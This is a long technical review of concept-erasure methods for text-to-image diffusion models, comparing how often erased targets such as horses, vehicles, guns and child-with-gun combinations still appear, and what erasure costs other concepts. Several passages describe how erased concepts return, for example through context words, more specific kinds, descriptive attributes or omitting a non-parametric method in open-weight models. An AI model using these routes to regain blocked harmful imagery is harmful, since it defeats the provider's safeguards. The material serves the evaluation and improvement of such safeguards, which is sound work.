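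Wang and colleagues tested context prompts, which use words that accompany the target, such as "jockey" and "saddle" for a horse. These words are less closely tied to the target than a title, which is almost another name for it. The researchers erased dog, bear, horse, cat and castle one at a time from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and generated about 200 images for each type of prompt. A CLIP classifier chose the best label for each image from a list of 65 concepts. Before erasure, the context prompts produced the unnamed target 58.7% of the time on average. The table gives the share of images that still showed it after erasure, for eight of the 13 methods.

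| Method | How it works | Target named | Context only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Switches off internal features | 21.6% | 27.6% |
| SEOT | Changes the encoded prompt | 17.4% | 24.5% |
| UCE | Closed-form edit | 19.4% | 10.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | Trains against recovery | 1.5% | 9.0% |
| SAFREE | Moves the encoded prompt away from the target | 8.6% | 8.4% |
| STEREO | Trains against recovery | 0.2% | 3.5% |
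| RECE | Closed-form edit, with a search for what remains | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| SLD | Steers each denoising step | 0.4% | 0.5% |

A test that only names the target can be misleading. AdvUnlearn almost never produces the target when the prompt names it, but the target appears six times as often when the prompt supplies only its context. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaks least. It steers the image away from the target during denoising, so it depends less on finding a particular word in the prompt. However, the four methods that leak least all heavily damage neighbouring concepts.

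The averages also hide large differences between targets. UCE's 10.5% has a standard deviation of 23.4 points across the five targets, which is almost the largest possible for five percentages with that average. One target must therefore have returned about 52% of the time and the other four almost never. An engineer who tested UCE on only one of those four would have concluded that it did not leak. SAeUron's average leaves out castle, which context prompts rarely produced even before erasure. Without castle, the average rate before erasure was about 71%, so SAeUron removed more than its position in the table suggests.

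These figures cover animals and castles. Wang and colleagues did not test harmful concepts. Their classifier also gives each image a single label, so it might miss a small horse behind a prominent jockey.

### Specific kinds of an erased category

Someone who erases "vehicle" presumably wants cars and buses to disappear too. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built a benchmark called SEE to test whether they do. They sorted 79 everyday objects from COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into 11 categories, leaving out people. Each prompt names an object and may add one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. They generated four images per prompt with each of six erasure methods and checked the results with CLIP and three models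 that answer questions about images.

Erasing a category usually had little effect on a model's ability to generate the objects in it. After "vehicle" was erased, prompts for particular vehicles still produced one 92% to 95% of the time, compared with 96% before. The rate stayed at 80% or more for all six methods in seven of the 11 categories (Saha and colleagues write eight, but their figures show seven). It fell most for kitchen objects, from 95% to between 59% and 66%. The lowest final rate was for indoor objects, at 57% to 62%, but their rate was only 86% before erasure.

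Some of the category names make the test harsh. "Outdoor" is an unlikely word for a bench, so editing the model's response to that word is unlikely to affect benches. But erasing "vehicle", "animal" and "food" worked no better, even though these are ordinary words for the things they cover.

Adding a description can also weaken erasure when the prompt names the target. Across 64 ways of describing an erased object, the object still appeared in 23% to 35% of images, down from about 92% before erasure. The rate rose as prompts differed more from the bare name. In one example, all the methods removed "a bird", but the models still drew a red bird.

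Saha and colleagues tried erasing "couch" as well as all 63 described versions of it. When they erased everything in one edit, couches still appeared in the pictures. Erasing the versions one after another worked better, but with two of the methods, something like a couch still appeared.

The benchmark also shows that erasing a noun can cause its adjectives to attach to other objects in the picture. Saha and colleagues prompted for an erased object with an attribute next to an object that should stay, such as a wooden bench and a bird. Before erasure, the second object wrongly took on the attribute in 35% of images, as measured by CLIP. After erasure, this rose to between 52% and 61%. For the bench prompt, the model removed the bench and drew a wooden bird, and the attention map for "wooden" moved from the bench to the bird.

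A later method does much better on specific kinds. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* introduces HGSS, which builds on an earlier method called Semantic Surgery. Both search the prompt for words related to the target and subtract them from the encoded prompt:

edited encoding = encoding − α · Σ weight × [E(word) − E(empty prompt)]

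E stands for the text encoder and α for the strength of the edit. Semantic Surgery finds the words to erase by their similarity to the target in CLIP, so it can miss "poodle" when the target is "mammal". HGSS also uses WordNet, a database that groups English words by category and lists poodles under mammals. Another rule prevents it from treating a baseball bat as an animal. During the early denoising steps, HGSS adjusts the encoding again to keep the remaining adjectives with their nouns.

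The table shows how often objects from an erased category still appeared on the SEE benchmark. The column for six methods gives the range across the methods Saha and colleagues tested, all of which edit or add parameters.

| Erased category | Before erasure | Six methods | Semantic Surgery | HGSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 96% | 92–95% | 21% | 6% |
| Animal | 93% | 90–95% | 34% | 2% |
| Food | 94% | 88–94% | 25% | 4% |
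| Furniture | 97% | 89–97% | 30% | 5% |
| Kitchen | 95% | 59–66% | 29% | 19% |
| Indoor | 86% | 57–62% | 31% | 25% |
| Average of all 11 | 92% | 81–84% | 30% | 10% |

Most of the gain over Semantic Surgery comes from the search for related words, which alone lowered the average from 29.54% to 12.19%. The adjustment during denoising lowered it further to 10.02%. HGSS is still weakest on kitchen and indoor objects. Many of these have compound names, where the rule about baseball bats makes the method more conservative.

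HGSS did less well when a prompt gave the erased object an attribute and also named another object. The erased object still appeared with its attribute in 41% of those images, compared with 24% to 33% for the six older methods. Attributes moved to the other object in 38% of images, close to the 35% before any erasure.

A hierarchy of kinds also can't cover everything in Wang and colleagues' context prompts, because jockeys and saddles are not kinds of horse. HGSS has a fallback that looks for similar words and might catch some of these, but the HGSS evaluation didn't test this.

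### Broad concepts

"Violence" is harder to define than "vehicle" because it has no clear list of members. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, show examples in which two existing methods, SAFREE and TRCE, suppressed bloodshed but left gunfights and riots. They argue that such methods treat a concept as a single direction in the model's internal space, but that a broad concept has several.

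Their own method looks for those directions. For each broad concept, they wrote 400 prompts that include it and a matching version of each that leaves it out. They generated four images from every version and measured how the two sets differed according to CLIP's image encoder. Similar differences went into the same group, and the centre of each group became a prototype, meant to capture one form of the concept. The software then learned a sequence of text vectors to represent each prototype. When a new prompt arrives, the method picks the closest prototype p and steers away from it:

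guided prediction = ε(x) + α · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)] − β · [ε(x, p) − ε(x)]

If no prototype is close enough, generation proceeds as usual.

Cai and colleagues tested this on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, using an automatic detector to flag the results. In the violence category, the detector flagged 40.1% of images from the unedited model and between 5.8% and 19.7% after erasure, depending on the method. Prototype guidance had the lowest rate, but it improved little on the best earlier methods, TRCE (6.2%) and ESD (6.3%). TRCE did better than prototype guidance on illegal activity and shocking content.

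An average over many prompts can't show whether the remaining images are a random few or come from a whole form of violence that the edit missed. The gunfights and riots suggest that whole forms can survive, but they are selected examples. A count for each form would be more informative. The detector also flags other kinds of inappropriate images, so a flagged image from a violence prompt may not show violence.

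### Erasing "gun"

Guns turn out to be among the easier targets. Li and colleagues erased the concept from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested it with ordinary prompts, using CLIP to decide whether a gun appeared. A gun still appeared in the following share of images:

| Method | Images with a gun |
|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not (FMN) | 26% |
| SPM | 22% |
| UCE | 8% |
| ESD | 2% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% |
| TICoE | 0% |

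The rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each method was tested on about 50 images. If so, ESD's 2% is one image, which is too small a difference to distinguish it from the two methods that scored 0%. TICoE also scored 0% on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 4% on version 1.4.

These results look much better than those for vehicles, even though the test included specific kinds of gun. Of the nine sample prompts in the supplement to *Beyond Text Prompts*, four use the word "gun" and the others name a revolver, a pistol or a shotgun. A likely reason for the difference is that a revolver is close to a gun in both meaning and appearance, while "vehicle" covers bicycles and aeroplanes. Objects in general are harder to erase than guns. With "church" as the target, ESD left 44% and UCE left 28%.

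Some of the older methods work better when given more words for the target. Li and colleagues also compared the methods after giving them all the same varied descriptions. The table doesn't name the target, but it is probably guns, because TICoE's scores match those from the gun experiment. UCE's score fell from 8% to 2%, FMN's from 26% to 16% and SPM's from 22% to 14%, while ESD's stayed at 2%. With the varied descriptions, UCE also did much more damage to pictures of cameras.

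An image that passes the test can still contain traces of the erased concept. When Li and colleagues gave TICoE fewer descriptions, some images kept weapon-like outlines and hands posed as if holding a gun. An erased concept also returns more often when people deliberately search for inputs that revive it than when they use ordinary prompts.

### How a combination survives

A model can still generate a picture of a child with a gun even if every erasure worked perfectly. If a provider erases nudity, gore and the styles of living artists, the model can still draw children and guns, so it can draw them together. With a method such as UCE, "child" and "gun" might even be on the list of concepts to keep.

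Erasing "violence" would not reliably stop a model from generating a picture of a child posing calmly with a rifle. The picture shows no blood, fight or riot, so it may not match any form of violence that the method has learned to suppress. A hierarchy of words would not necessarily help either, because a gun is a kind of weapon, not a kind of violence.

A combination can also survive after the provider erases one of its parts. If the provider erases "gun", the model might still generate one when the prompt uses a more specific word or describes a setting where guns are common, such as a battlefield or a hunt. If the picture also contains a child, the combination reappears. Erasing "child" would leave a similar problem, because a prompt that mentions a classroom or a playground suggests children without naming them.

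This could happen more or less often than it does with guns alone. Li and colleagues' sample prompts describe guns on their own, for example in a museum or on a book cover. In "a child with a gun", CLIP's text encoder mixes the earlier words into the vector for "gun", which moves it away from the vector that the edit targeted. The edit may therefore work less well, which would fit Saha and colleagues' finding that erasure weakens as descriptions grow longer. But children probably appear with guns less often than soldiers do in training images, so a child in the prompt may make a gun less likely to return.

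To find out how often the combination survives, a study would have to erase "gun" alone and then count pictures of children with weapons, and none of these studies did. Saha and colleagues left people out of their benchmark, and Wang and colleagues targeted animals and objects. The 2% for ESD is therefore a rate for guns on their own and can't be used as the rate for children with weapons.

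## Can a combination be erased while its parts are kept?

Researchers can erase the combination of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in sketch style, while the model keeps most of its ability to draw cats and sketches separately. Harmful combinations are harder to erase. In an independent test on harmful pairs, a method designed to erase combinations failed to prevent the harmful result in 62% of images.

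### "Kids with guns"

Kumari and colleagues ran an early test using concept ablation. They trained the model to make the same predictions for "kids with guns" (the target) as it already made for "kids" (the anchor). To preserve each concept on its own, they also continued the model's normal training on separate images of kids and of guns.

The edit changed only the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, so it may have relied on CLIP giving "guns" a different vector when the word follows "kids".

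Kumari and colleagues then generated images from prompts for kids with guns and used CLIP to compare the images with each word:

| Word | CLIP score before | CLIP score after |
|---|---|---|
| "kids" | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| "guns" | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The standard error of these scores is below 0.005, so the drop for "guns" is not due to chance. In the sample images, the edited model generates children without guns when prompted for the combination. Its samples for "kids" alone and "guns" alone look much like the original model's.

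It is hard to tell from the score how often a gun still appears. CLIP assigns some similarity to almost any pairing of image and word, so a picture of children without guns would not score 0 for "guns". If such pictures scored 0.50 and pictures with guns scored 0.60, an average of 0.52 would mean that one image in five still had a gun. If pictures without guns scored 0.52, the same average could mean that none did. Kumari and colleagues don't report a score for pictures without guns or a count of pictures with them.

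Both scores also come from images made with the erased phrase. The 0.62 for "kids" means the model still draws children when someone asks for children with guns. The sample images are the only evidence of how it handles ordinary requests for children or guns. The experiment covers only one pair. After the same method was used elsewhere, the model could still produce Van Gogh's Starry Night when given the title, so success with one phrase is weak evidence that the method would also block "a boy with a rifle."

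### From one phrase to a theme

Nie and colleagues set a harder goal. The edited model should be much less likely to produce images of a theme, such as underage drinking, but remain nearly as good as before at every other theme. For simplicity, they assume that each image contains only one concept or one combination.

Their method is called Concept Graph-based high-level Feature Decoupling (CoGFD). It first lists different ways to express the theme and then edits the model.

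Two agents based on GPT-4 write the list. The Generator receives a theme and one combination, such as "kids drink wine". It splits the combination into its parts (kid, drink and wine), then lists equivalents and special cases of the combination and of each part. The Reviewer looks for mistakes and sends the work back until it finds none. The software then picks one of the new combinations and repeats the process, collecting the results in a graph whose links represent conjunction, equivalence or inclusion.

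In one example, the Generator listed "youth drinks beverage" as a case of kids drinking wine, which would have covered a teenager with lemonade. The Reviewer changed it to "alcoholic beverages", but accepted alcohol as an equivalent of wine and "alcoholic beverage" as a kind of wine. These mistakes do little harm here because a child with a beer also fits the theme. With another theme, a loose equivalence could include harmless images.

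The second stage compares the model being edited with a frozen copy of the original. Let D(p) be the difference between their noise predictions for a prompt p, added up over the early denoising steps. For a combination m with parts c₁ to cₖ,

loss = α · exp(−D(m)) + (1 − α) · exp(D(c₁) + … + D(cₖ))

The first term shrinks as the prediction for the combination moves away from the original. The second grows as the predictions for the parts move. Nie and colleagues set α to 0.1, which gives keeping the parts much more weight than erasing the combination. Before training, every distance is 0 and the loss is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. Even complete erasure can lower the loss by only 0.1, because the first term can't go below 0. For the loss to end up below 1, the parts' distances must add up to less than ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105, however far the combination moves. This limit protects only the parts in the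 graph, and only during the early steps.

Kumari and colleagues trained the model to generate kids when prompted for "kids with guns". CoGFD's loss has no such anchor and only pushes the output for the combination away from what the model generated before, so the new image could lose the child, the gun or both.

Nie and colleagues edit the early steps because those steps set a picture's main structures, and so largely determine whether a child and a gun appear together.

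### What happens to the parts

Nie and colleagues tested this choice on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 everyday objects in 50 painting styles. They restricted the edit to different ranges of Stable Diffusion 1.5's 1,000 noise levels. Generation starts at level 1,000, so the highest levels are the earliest steps. The CLIP scores in the table are on a different scale from Kumari and colleagues' scores. A good edit lowers the score for the combination and preserves the scores for its parts.

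| Noise levels edited | Combination | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.13 | 31.40 |
| 0–250 | 30.97 | 30.24 |
| 250–500 | 31.05 | 30.09 |
| 500–750 | 29.57 | 29.90 |
| 750–1,000 | 22.38 | 29.75 |
| 990–1,000 | 23.09 | 30.05 |

The parts lose 1.2 to 1.7 points whichever quarter of the noise levels the edit covers, but the combination loses far more when the edit covers the noisiest quarter, which corresponds to the earliest steps. Editing only the noisiest 1% of levels works almost as well as editing that whole quarter.

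The results also depend on the graph. Without the conjunction links, the loss has no parts to protect, and the parts' score falls to 25.02. Without the equivalence links, the edit covers fewer ways of expressing the combination, so the combination's score stays at 27.72.

Nie and colleagues also compared CoGFD with five other methods on 100 combinations of ten objects and ten styles. They erased each combination until a classifier recognised neither the object nor the style in images generated for that combination. They then prompted for the same object in other styles, and for other objects in the same style. The table shows how often the classifier recognised the object in the first set of images and the style in the second.

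| Method | Object recognised | Style recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| CoGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 42.8% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| Concept ablation | 80.9% | 71.8% |
| FMN | 69.4% | 89.7% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

SalUn, which edits the parameters most sensitive to the target, keeps objects about as well as CoGFD but loses more than half of the style images. It seems to break up the combination largely by removing the style, while FMN does more damage to the object. CoGFD is the only method that scores above 90% on both objects and styles.

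Most of CoGFD's remaining damage to objects also affects images unrelated to the erased combination. The classifier recognised 94.6% of objects in images that shared neither part with the combination, and 93.7% when the erased object appeared in other styles. Sharing a part had a clearer effect on style recognition, which was 97.5% for unrelated images and 92.2% for the erased style. On COCO captions, FID, a measure of distance from real photographs, rose from 14.55 to 14.91 after editing with CoGFD, compared with 15.21 for ESD and 15.73 for UCE.

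The rule for when to stop training is stricter than the goal requires. Someone who wants to block a cat in sketch style could accept a photograph of a cat, but here training continued until both the cat and the sketch style had disappeared. This may make some of the older methods look more destructive than they need to be. It also means a high score doesn't guarantee a sensible picture in place of the erased combination.

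A style and an object are also easier to separate than a child and a gun, because the style affects texture and colour across the whole picture, while the object mainly affects shapes. A child holding a gun involves two things in a particular relation. Nie and colleagues present a case study of a similar pair, a child with flowers, using three sample prompts each for the pair, the child and the flowers. In these samples, CoGFD removed the combination and kept the child and the flowers.

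### The same theme in other words

Nie and colleagues built a dataset called HarmfulCmb to test harmful themes. Five of its ten themes involve minors drinking, smoking, driving, working or using weapons. The others are weapons in schools, drink-driving, smoking during pregnancy, Muslims with pork and Muslims with alcohol. They used ChatGPT to generate wordings for each theme, then checked the resulting images until they had 100 suitable wordings per theme.

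For each theme, the researchers erased one combination, such as "child holding a gun". They then used five random seeds to generate images for each of the other 99 wordings, and people judged whether the resulting 495 images per theme showed the theme. CoGFD produced fewer harmful images than the five other methods on all ten themes.

The size of the improvement is unclear. Nie and colleagues show the counts only as bars, on an axis labelled up to 80, and don't state whether the counts are out of 495 images or 99 wordings. A bar of 80 would mean 16% of the images or 81% of the wordings. The chart also has no bar for the unedited model, so readers can't tell from it how much any method reduced the theme.

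CoGFD had an advantage in this comparison because only CoGFD expanded the single combination into a list. Some of the other methods could have used such a list, as UCE did when Li and colleagues gave it varied descriptions of its target. The HarmfulCmb results therefore don't show how much of CoGFD's benefit came from its list and how much came from its loss. A fairer test would give every method the same list.

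The list and the test wordings probably also resemble each other, since language models from the same company wrote both. Real users' wordings might differ more. The Generator had a further advantage on underage weapon use, because the worked example in its instructions is about children and guns and lists kinds of each.

The tests of CoGFD on HarmfulCmb count harmful images but don't measure whether the edited models can still generate children, guns or schools. The measurements of which concepts the models retain come mainly from tests on objects in painting styles.

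### Harmful pairs in a larger model

Zhang and colleagues measured how well methods erase combinations and how well they keep the parts, using the same pairs for both. They applied nine methods, including CoGFD, to SDXL, a larger model than Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used ten pairs from TwoHamsters, their collection of 51 pairs of concepts that are harmless separately but harmful together. An automatic classifier judged the images. The table shows CoGFD, two older methods, and KSCU, which avoided the most harm and which some of the same researchers developed.

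| Measure | Original | CoGFD | UCE | ESD | KSCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful result avoided | 22.8% | 37.6% | 38.6% | 39.9% | 44.6% |
| Harm avoided when both concepts appear | 6.2% | 11.8% | 10.8% | 14.9% | 13.1% |
| Both concepts of the erased pair drawn | 81.3% | 69.6% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 61.0% |
| Single concepts drawn | 95.9% | 95.4% | 93.1% | 93.3% | 91.3% |
| Both concepts of unrelated pairs drawn | 88.5% | 74.5% | 70.2% | 71.9% | 71.4% |

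CoGFD reduced the share of harmful images from 77% to 62%. It kept single concepts almost intact, as intended, but it no longer removed the harm better than the older methods.

CoGFD made the model 14 points worse at drawing unrelated pairs (last row) and only 12 points worse at drawing the erased pair. The edit may therefore have weakened the model's general ability to draw two things together instead of removing one pair. The two rates come from different prompts, so a difference of two points means little, but an edit aimed at one pair should have affected that pair much more. Some of the drop for unrelated pairs may have another cause, because adding a system prompt or a negative prompt also lowered that rate, by 10 and 17 points respectively, without changing the model's parameters.

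The choice of model probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. Before erasure, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew both requested concepts for 48% of TwoHamsters' harmful prompts, compared with 77% for SDXL and 93% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Zhang and colleagues also used each method's default settings, and most of the methods were tuned for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so better settings might improve the results on SDXL.

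The classifier is a less likely explanation. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.83 on TwoHamsters images and at 0.49 on HarmfulCmb images, whose combinations it had not seen in training.

A harmful combination may also have no separate representation for an edit to remove. Zhang and colleagues found that attention maps from FLUX.1 picked out the individual concepts but not the harmful relation between them. In CLIP's image space, pictures of harmful pairs lay near or between pictures of their parts and did not form a separate cluster. These findings support the explanation but do not establish it, because the attention maps were selected examples and the CLIP result comes from a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances.

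Neither study tried CoGFD on FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion 3.5. CoGFD would need adapting for these models because they lack the cross-attention layers it edits. The problem remains in the newest models. OpenAI's GPT-image-2 avoided the harmful result for 16% of text prompts, and for only 4% when it drew both concepts.

### Later methods

Later researchers have made more progress with combinations of an object and a style. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) modifies SAeUron, the method that switches off features in a sparse autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder only has to reproduce the model's internal activity, so "dogs in cartoon style" and "flowers in cartoon style" can share features. Switching off the features for cartoon dogs then also damages cartoon flowers.

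Their version, SAEParate, adds a training goal that separates combinations. For an example i and another example j of the same combination, the added loss is

−log [ exp(uᵢ · uⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ · uₖ / τ) ]

Each u is an example's list of feature values, scaled to length one, and the sum runs over all the other examples in the batch. The number τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near examples from far ones. The loss falls when examples of the same combination move closer together and other examples move away. It more strongly separates combinations that share only an object or a style. To erase a combination, the software finds the combination's most distinctive features and multiplies them by a negative number during generation.

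Kim and colleagues tested this on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained further on UnlearnCanvas:

| Method | Combination erased | Style kept | Object kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEParate | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| SAeUron | 63.0% | 17.0% | 75.8% |
| SalUn | 42.2% | 62.5% | 70.9% |
| UCE | 76.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| ESD | 91.4% | 4.9% | 14.7% |

SAEParate erases about as many combinations as ESD while keeping most of what ESD destroys. The comparison did not include CoGFD, and scores from the two papers are inconsistent. On the same benchmark, UCE kept 87% of objects and 73% of styles in Nie and colleagues' test but about 5% of each in the SAEParate comparison, so the test procedure can evidently affect scores as much as the method does.

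Kim and colleagues also adapted SAEParate to the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5. In a preliminary test, it erased more than SAeUron and had a better overall average. But SAEParate leaves the generator's parameters unchanged, so anyone running an open-weight model can omit it.

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concepts Erasing*, dealt with several combinations at once. Their example is a platform that wants to block weapons in cartoon styles but allow realistic weapons and harmless cartoons. Their method, Domain Manifold Unlearning (DMU), keeps a running average, μ, of the U-Net's internal features for an object in its permitted styles. With μ and a new image's features, f, both scaled to length one, training raises μ · f for permitted styles and lowers it for forbidden ones. Ordinary denoising training continues at the same time on everything except the forbidden images.

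Xiao and colleagues removed six combinations by default. When they removed all six together, DMU erased 87% of the forbidden images, and a classifier recognised the object in 89% of images in other styles and recognised other objects in 86%. UCE erased 82%, but the two recognition rates were only 57% and 48%. When they removed the combinations one after another, DMU erased 91%, with recognition rates of 84% and 83%. ESD erased all the forbidden images in that setting, but the classifier recognised the object in only 12% of images in permitted styles. They found that earlier methods do more damage as removal requests accumulate.

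DMU was also tested on Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, but all the combinations tested consist of an object in a visual style. Neither DMU nor SAEParate has yet been shown to block images of a child holding a gun while leaving the model able to generate children and guns separately.

Other software reuses CoGFD's name or idea without testing its results. eval-learn, a toolkit for comparing erasure methods, includes a version of CoGFD. Its documentation, *CoGFD*, describes a different loss that pulls the combination towards the model's prediction for an empty prompt. By default, this version uses four or five fixed prompts instead of a graph. The documentation reports no results, so it is not a replication. HGSS removes one target from a prompt that names several objects, despite the word "compositional" in its paper's title.

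### Too many combinations to list

Even a perfect method for erasing combinations would need to know which ones to erase. Suppose a model knows n = 1,000 concepts. The number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2 = 499,500

and the number of triples is

n(n − 1)(n − 2) / 6 = 166,167,000

At ten seconds each, one person could review the pairs in about 1,400 hours. The triples would take about 460,000 hours, or more than 200 working years. With 10,000 concepts, there would be about 50 million pairs.

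Even a complete list would not be enough, because the same concepts can also appear in a harmless picture, such as a family dinner where only the adults drink. The list would also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new meme or cultural association can make a previously harmless combination harmful.

Working with themes reduces the number of decisions because one theme covers many combinations, but each theme can still be worded in many ways. In Nie and colleagues' example for underage drinking, the graph contains seven terms for the child, six for drinking and seven for the wine, including the original words. That makes 7 × 6 × 7 = 294 combinations, of which the first round of the graph lists only six. The edit therefore has to work on wordings that were not listed. Results on HarmfulCmb suggest that it does to some extent, at least for wordings proposed by ChatGPT.

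Someone must also think of each harmful theme in advance. Nie and colleagues note that no established list of harmful combinations exists. Their graph only expands themes that someone has already named, and SAEParate and DMU need labelled examples of what to erase.

### Who decides which combinations are harmful?

Some of HarmfulCmb's themes are easy to justify. Underage drinking and child labour put children at risk, and drunk drivers endanger other people. The two themes about Muslims are more disputable because their test prompts include adults choosing what to eat or drink, such as an elderly Muslim tasting pork for the first time and a woman in a hijab with a cocktail.

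A provider might block such images because people could use them to mock Muslims or insult their religion. Nie and colleagues give only a general reason for their choice of themes, which is that the combinations may raise ethical or legal concerns. They also write that the dataset covers only risks related to minors, but at least four of its ten themes do not involve minors.

One argument against blocking images of Muslims drinking alcohol or eating pork is that some Muslims do these things, and a novelist or film-maker may have good reason to show it. Erasing the theme would apply one view of a religion's rules to everyone the model depicts as Muslim. The model would have to rely on cues such as a hijab, so it might block an image of a woman drinking a cocktail only because she wears one. The same picture can also be insulting in one setting and ordinary in another, and an edit to the model's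 parameters can't take the setting into account.

Zhang and colleagues chose their 51 pairs through a more elaborate procedure. They began with the policies of OpenAI, Midjourney, Google and Meta, along with earlier benchmarks. They then asked a language model to propose pairs while role-playing people of different occupations, faiths, races, ages and genders, and experts selected from the results.

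The list still contains debatable choices. It includes Muslims with pork and Indians with beef, and the second pairing treats a nationality as if it were a religion. The simulated people were Jewish, Buddhist, Christian or Muslim, but none were Hindu. The list also counts a child in an arcade as underage gambling, although many arcades offer ordinary games for children.

Three annotators, all co-authors on the paper, checked whether the images showed the intended concepts and matched their safety labels. Their agreement score was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. This score doesn't measure whether the people depicted would consider the pairs harmful. Classifying the pairs also caused disputes, especially over whether pairs that insult a religion count as hate, harassment or humiliation.

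A poor decision to erase a theme is harder to correct than a poor filter rule. A provider can delete the rule, but restoring an erased theme requires a new version of the model. If the model is open-weight, the theme stays erased for people who have already downloaded it until they replace their copy.

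## What does erasure cost the concepts that should stay?

If an edited model still generates some guns, its developer could erase the concept more aggressively by training for longer or on more varied prompts for guns. More aggressive erasure usually does more damage to other concepts, especially those close in meaning to the target. Wang and colleagues compared 13 methods and found none that, on average, both removed the target from more than 90% of images and kept more than 80% of the model's accuracy on neighbouring concepts. The damage varies widely between targets and between methods, so a developer has some control over it.

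### A lower bound on the damage

Wang and colleagues argue that part of the damage is unavoidable. They start from κ, the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy, and derive

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

The number ε is the highest chance, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target, so perfect erasure means ε = 0. The number γ limits the damage to other concepts: it is the most that the edit may move, on average, the vectors that prompts about them produce inside the model. L is the model's sensitivity, the most that the chance of drawing a concept can change when a vector moves by one unit.

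With "horse" as the target, the proof goes as follows:

1. Take a prompt that produced a horse before the edit. The proof treats the chance of a horse as 1 before the edit, and it must be at most ε afterwards, a fall of at least 1 − ε. The chance changes by at most L per unit of movement, so the prompt's vector must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.
2. Other concepts occupy a share κ of the horse region. Assume that at least the same share of prompts about other concepts have vectors in this shared part, and that those vectors move as far as the horse vectors do.
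3. The average movement for prompts about other concepts is then at least κ × (1 − ε)/L, even if every vector outside the shared part stays still.

If κ is above zero, ε and γ therefore can't both be zero.

Step 1 assumes the model is smooth, meaning a small movement never changes the picture drastically. Wang and colleagues checked this by rewording prompts for the unedited model. Across hundreds of prompt pairs, the chance of drawing a concept never changed by more than 0.174 per unit of movement. But the proof needs smoothness when the prompt stays the same and the model is edited, which this check doesn't cover.

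Step 2 turns overlap in volume into overlap in probability, which is harder to justify. Wang and colleagues write that this step holds when prompts spread roughly evenly over each concept's region, but it can fail even then. Suppose the horse region has a volume of 10, other concepts share 8 of it, and all other concepts together occupy a volume of 1,000. Then κ is 0.8, but evenly spread prompts about other concepts would land in the shared part only 0.8% of the time. The step is more plausible if "other concepts" means only close neighbours, such as ponies and donkeys.

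The same step assumes that a donkey prompt must move because horse prompts with similar vectors do. The donkey prompt never produced a horse, so erasing horses doesn't by itself require it to move. An edit that used a difference between the horse and donkey prompts elsewhere in the network might not move the donkey prompt.

Even if every assumption holds, the bound describes movement inside the model, not visible damage. L limits how much a picture can change when its vector moves, but it doesn't set a minimum change. The vector for "donkey" could move a long way and still produce a good picture of a donkey, so only experiments can show whether the pictures get worse.

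### Horses and castles

Wang and colleagues measured how far five fine-tuning methods moved the vectors of neighbouring concepts. For STEREO, the most thorough of them, they set ε to 0.035, the average rate at which the target returned under prompts that gave only its context. With L at about 0.0033, the formula gives these minimums:

| Target | κ | Calculation | Minimum movement | Measured movement |
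|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.81 | 0.81 × 0.965 / 0.0033 | 237 | 233.4 |
| Castle | 0.27 | 0.27 × 0.965 / 0.0033 | 79 | 75.9 |

The measured values fall slightly below the supposed minimums because the L used, 0.0033, is a middle value. With L at 0.0035, the bound holds for all five targets.

The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang and colleagues calculated L from these same measurements by assuming that STEREO moved the neighbours by exactly the minimum. The match therefore tests only whether one L suits every target. STEREO's values of L run from 0.0032 to 0.0035, but four of the five targets are animals with similar κ and similar movement, so the test depends mostly on the fifth target, castle. For the other four methods, the values of L vary by 24% to 57%.

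The theorem applies only when κ and the movement are measured at the same layer, but Wang and colleagues measured κ in the middle of the network and the movement at a later layer. At the later layer, κ is 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat, yet castle's neighbours moved by 75.9 and cat's by 234.2. With these κ values, L would have to range from about 0.0015 for cat to 0.0050 for castle, so a single value no longer fits. A looser prediction does better, since castle's neighbours moved least under all five methods.

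The reworded prompts give a value of L, 0.174, that wasn't fitted to the result, so it can be used to check the bound. It applies to averaged vectors and isn't comparable with 0.0033. After STEREO erased "horse", context prompts still produced horses 7.5% of the time, so the minimum shift is 0.81 × 0.925 / 0.174 = 4.3. STEREO moved the averaged vectors for pony, donkey and deer by about 9, and those for castle and car by 2.1. These shifts are consistent with the bound if it applies to neighbouring concepts, but not if it applies to an average over mostly unrelated ones.

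### Thirteen methods compared

For this comparison, Wang and colleagues used the same model, Stable Diffusion v1.4, and the same five targets as in their tests of context prompts. The table shows how often the target was absent from images whose prompts named it, and how accurately the edited model drew neighbouring and unrelated concepts compared with the original model.

| Method | Target erased | Neighbours kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
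|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| EDiff | 79.4% | 73.4% | 95.8% |
| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
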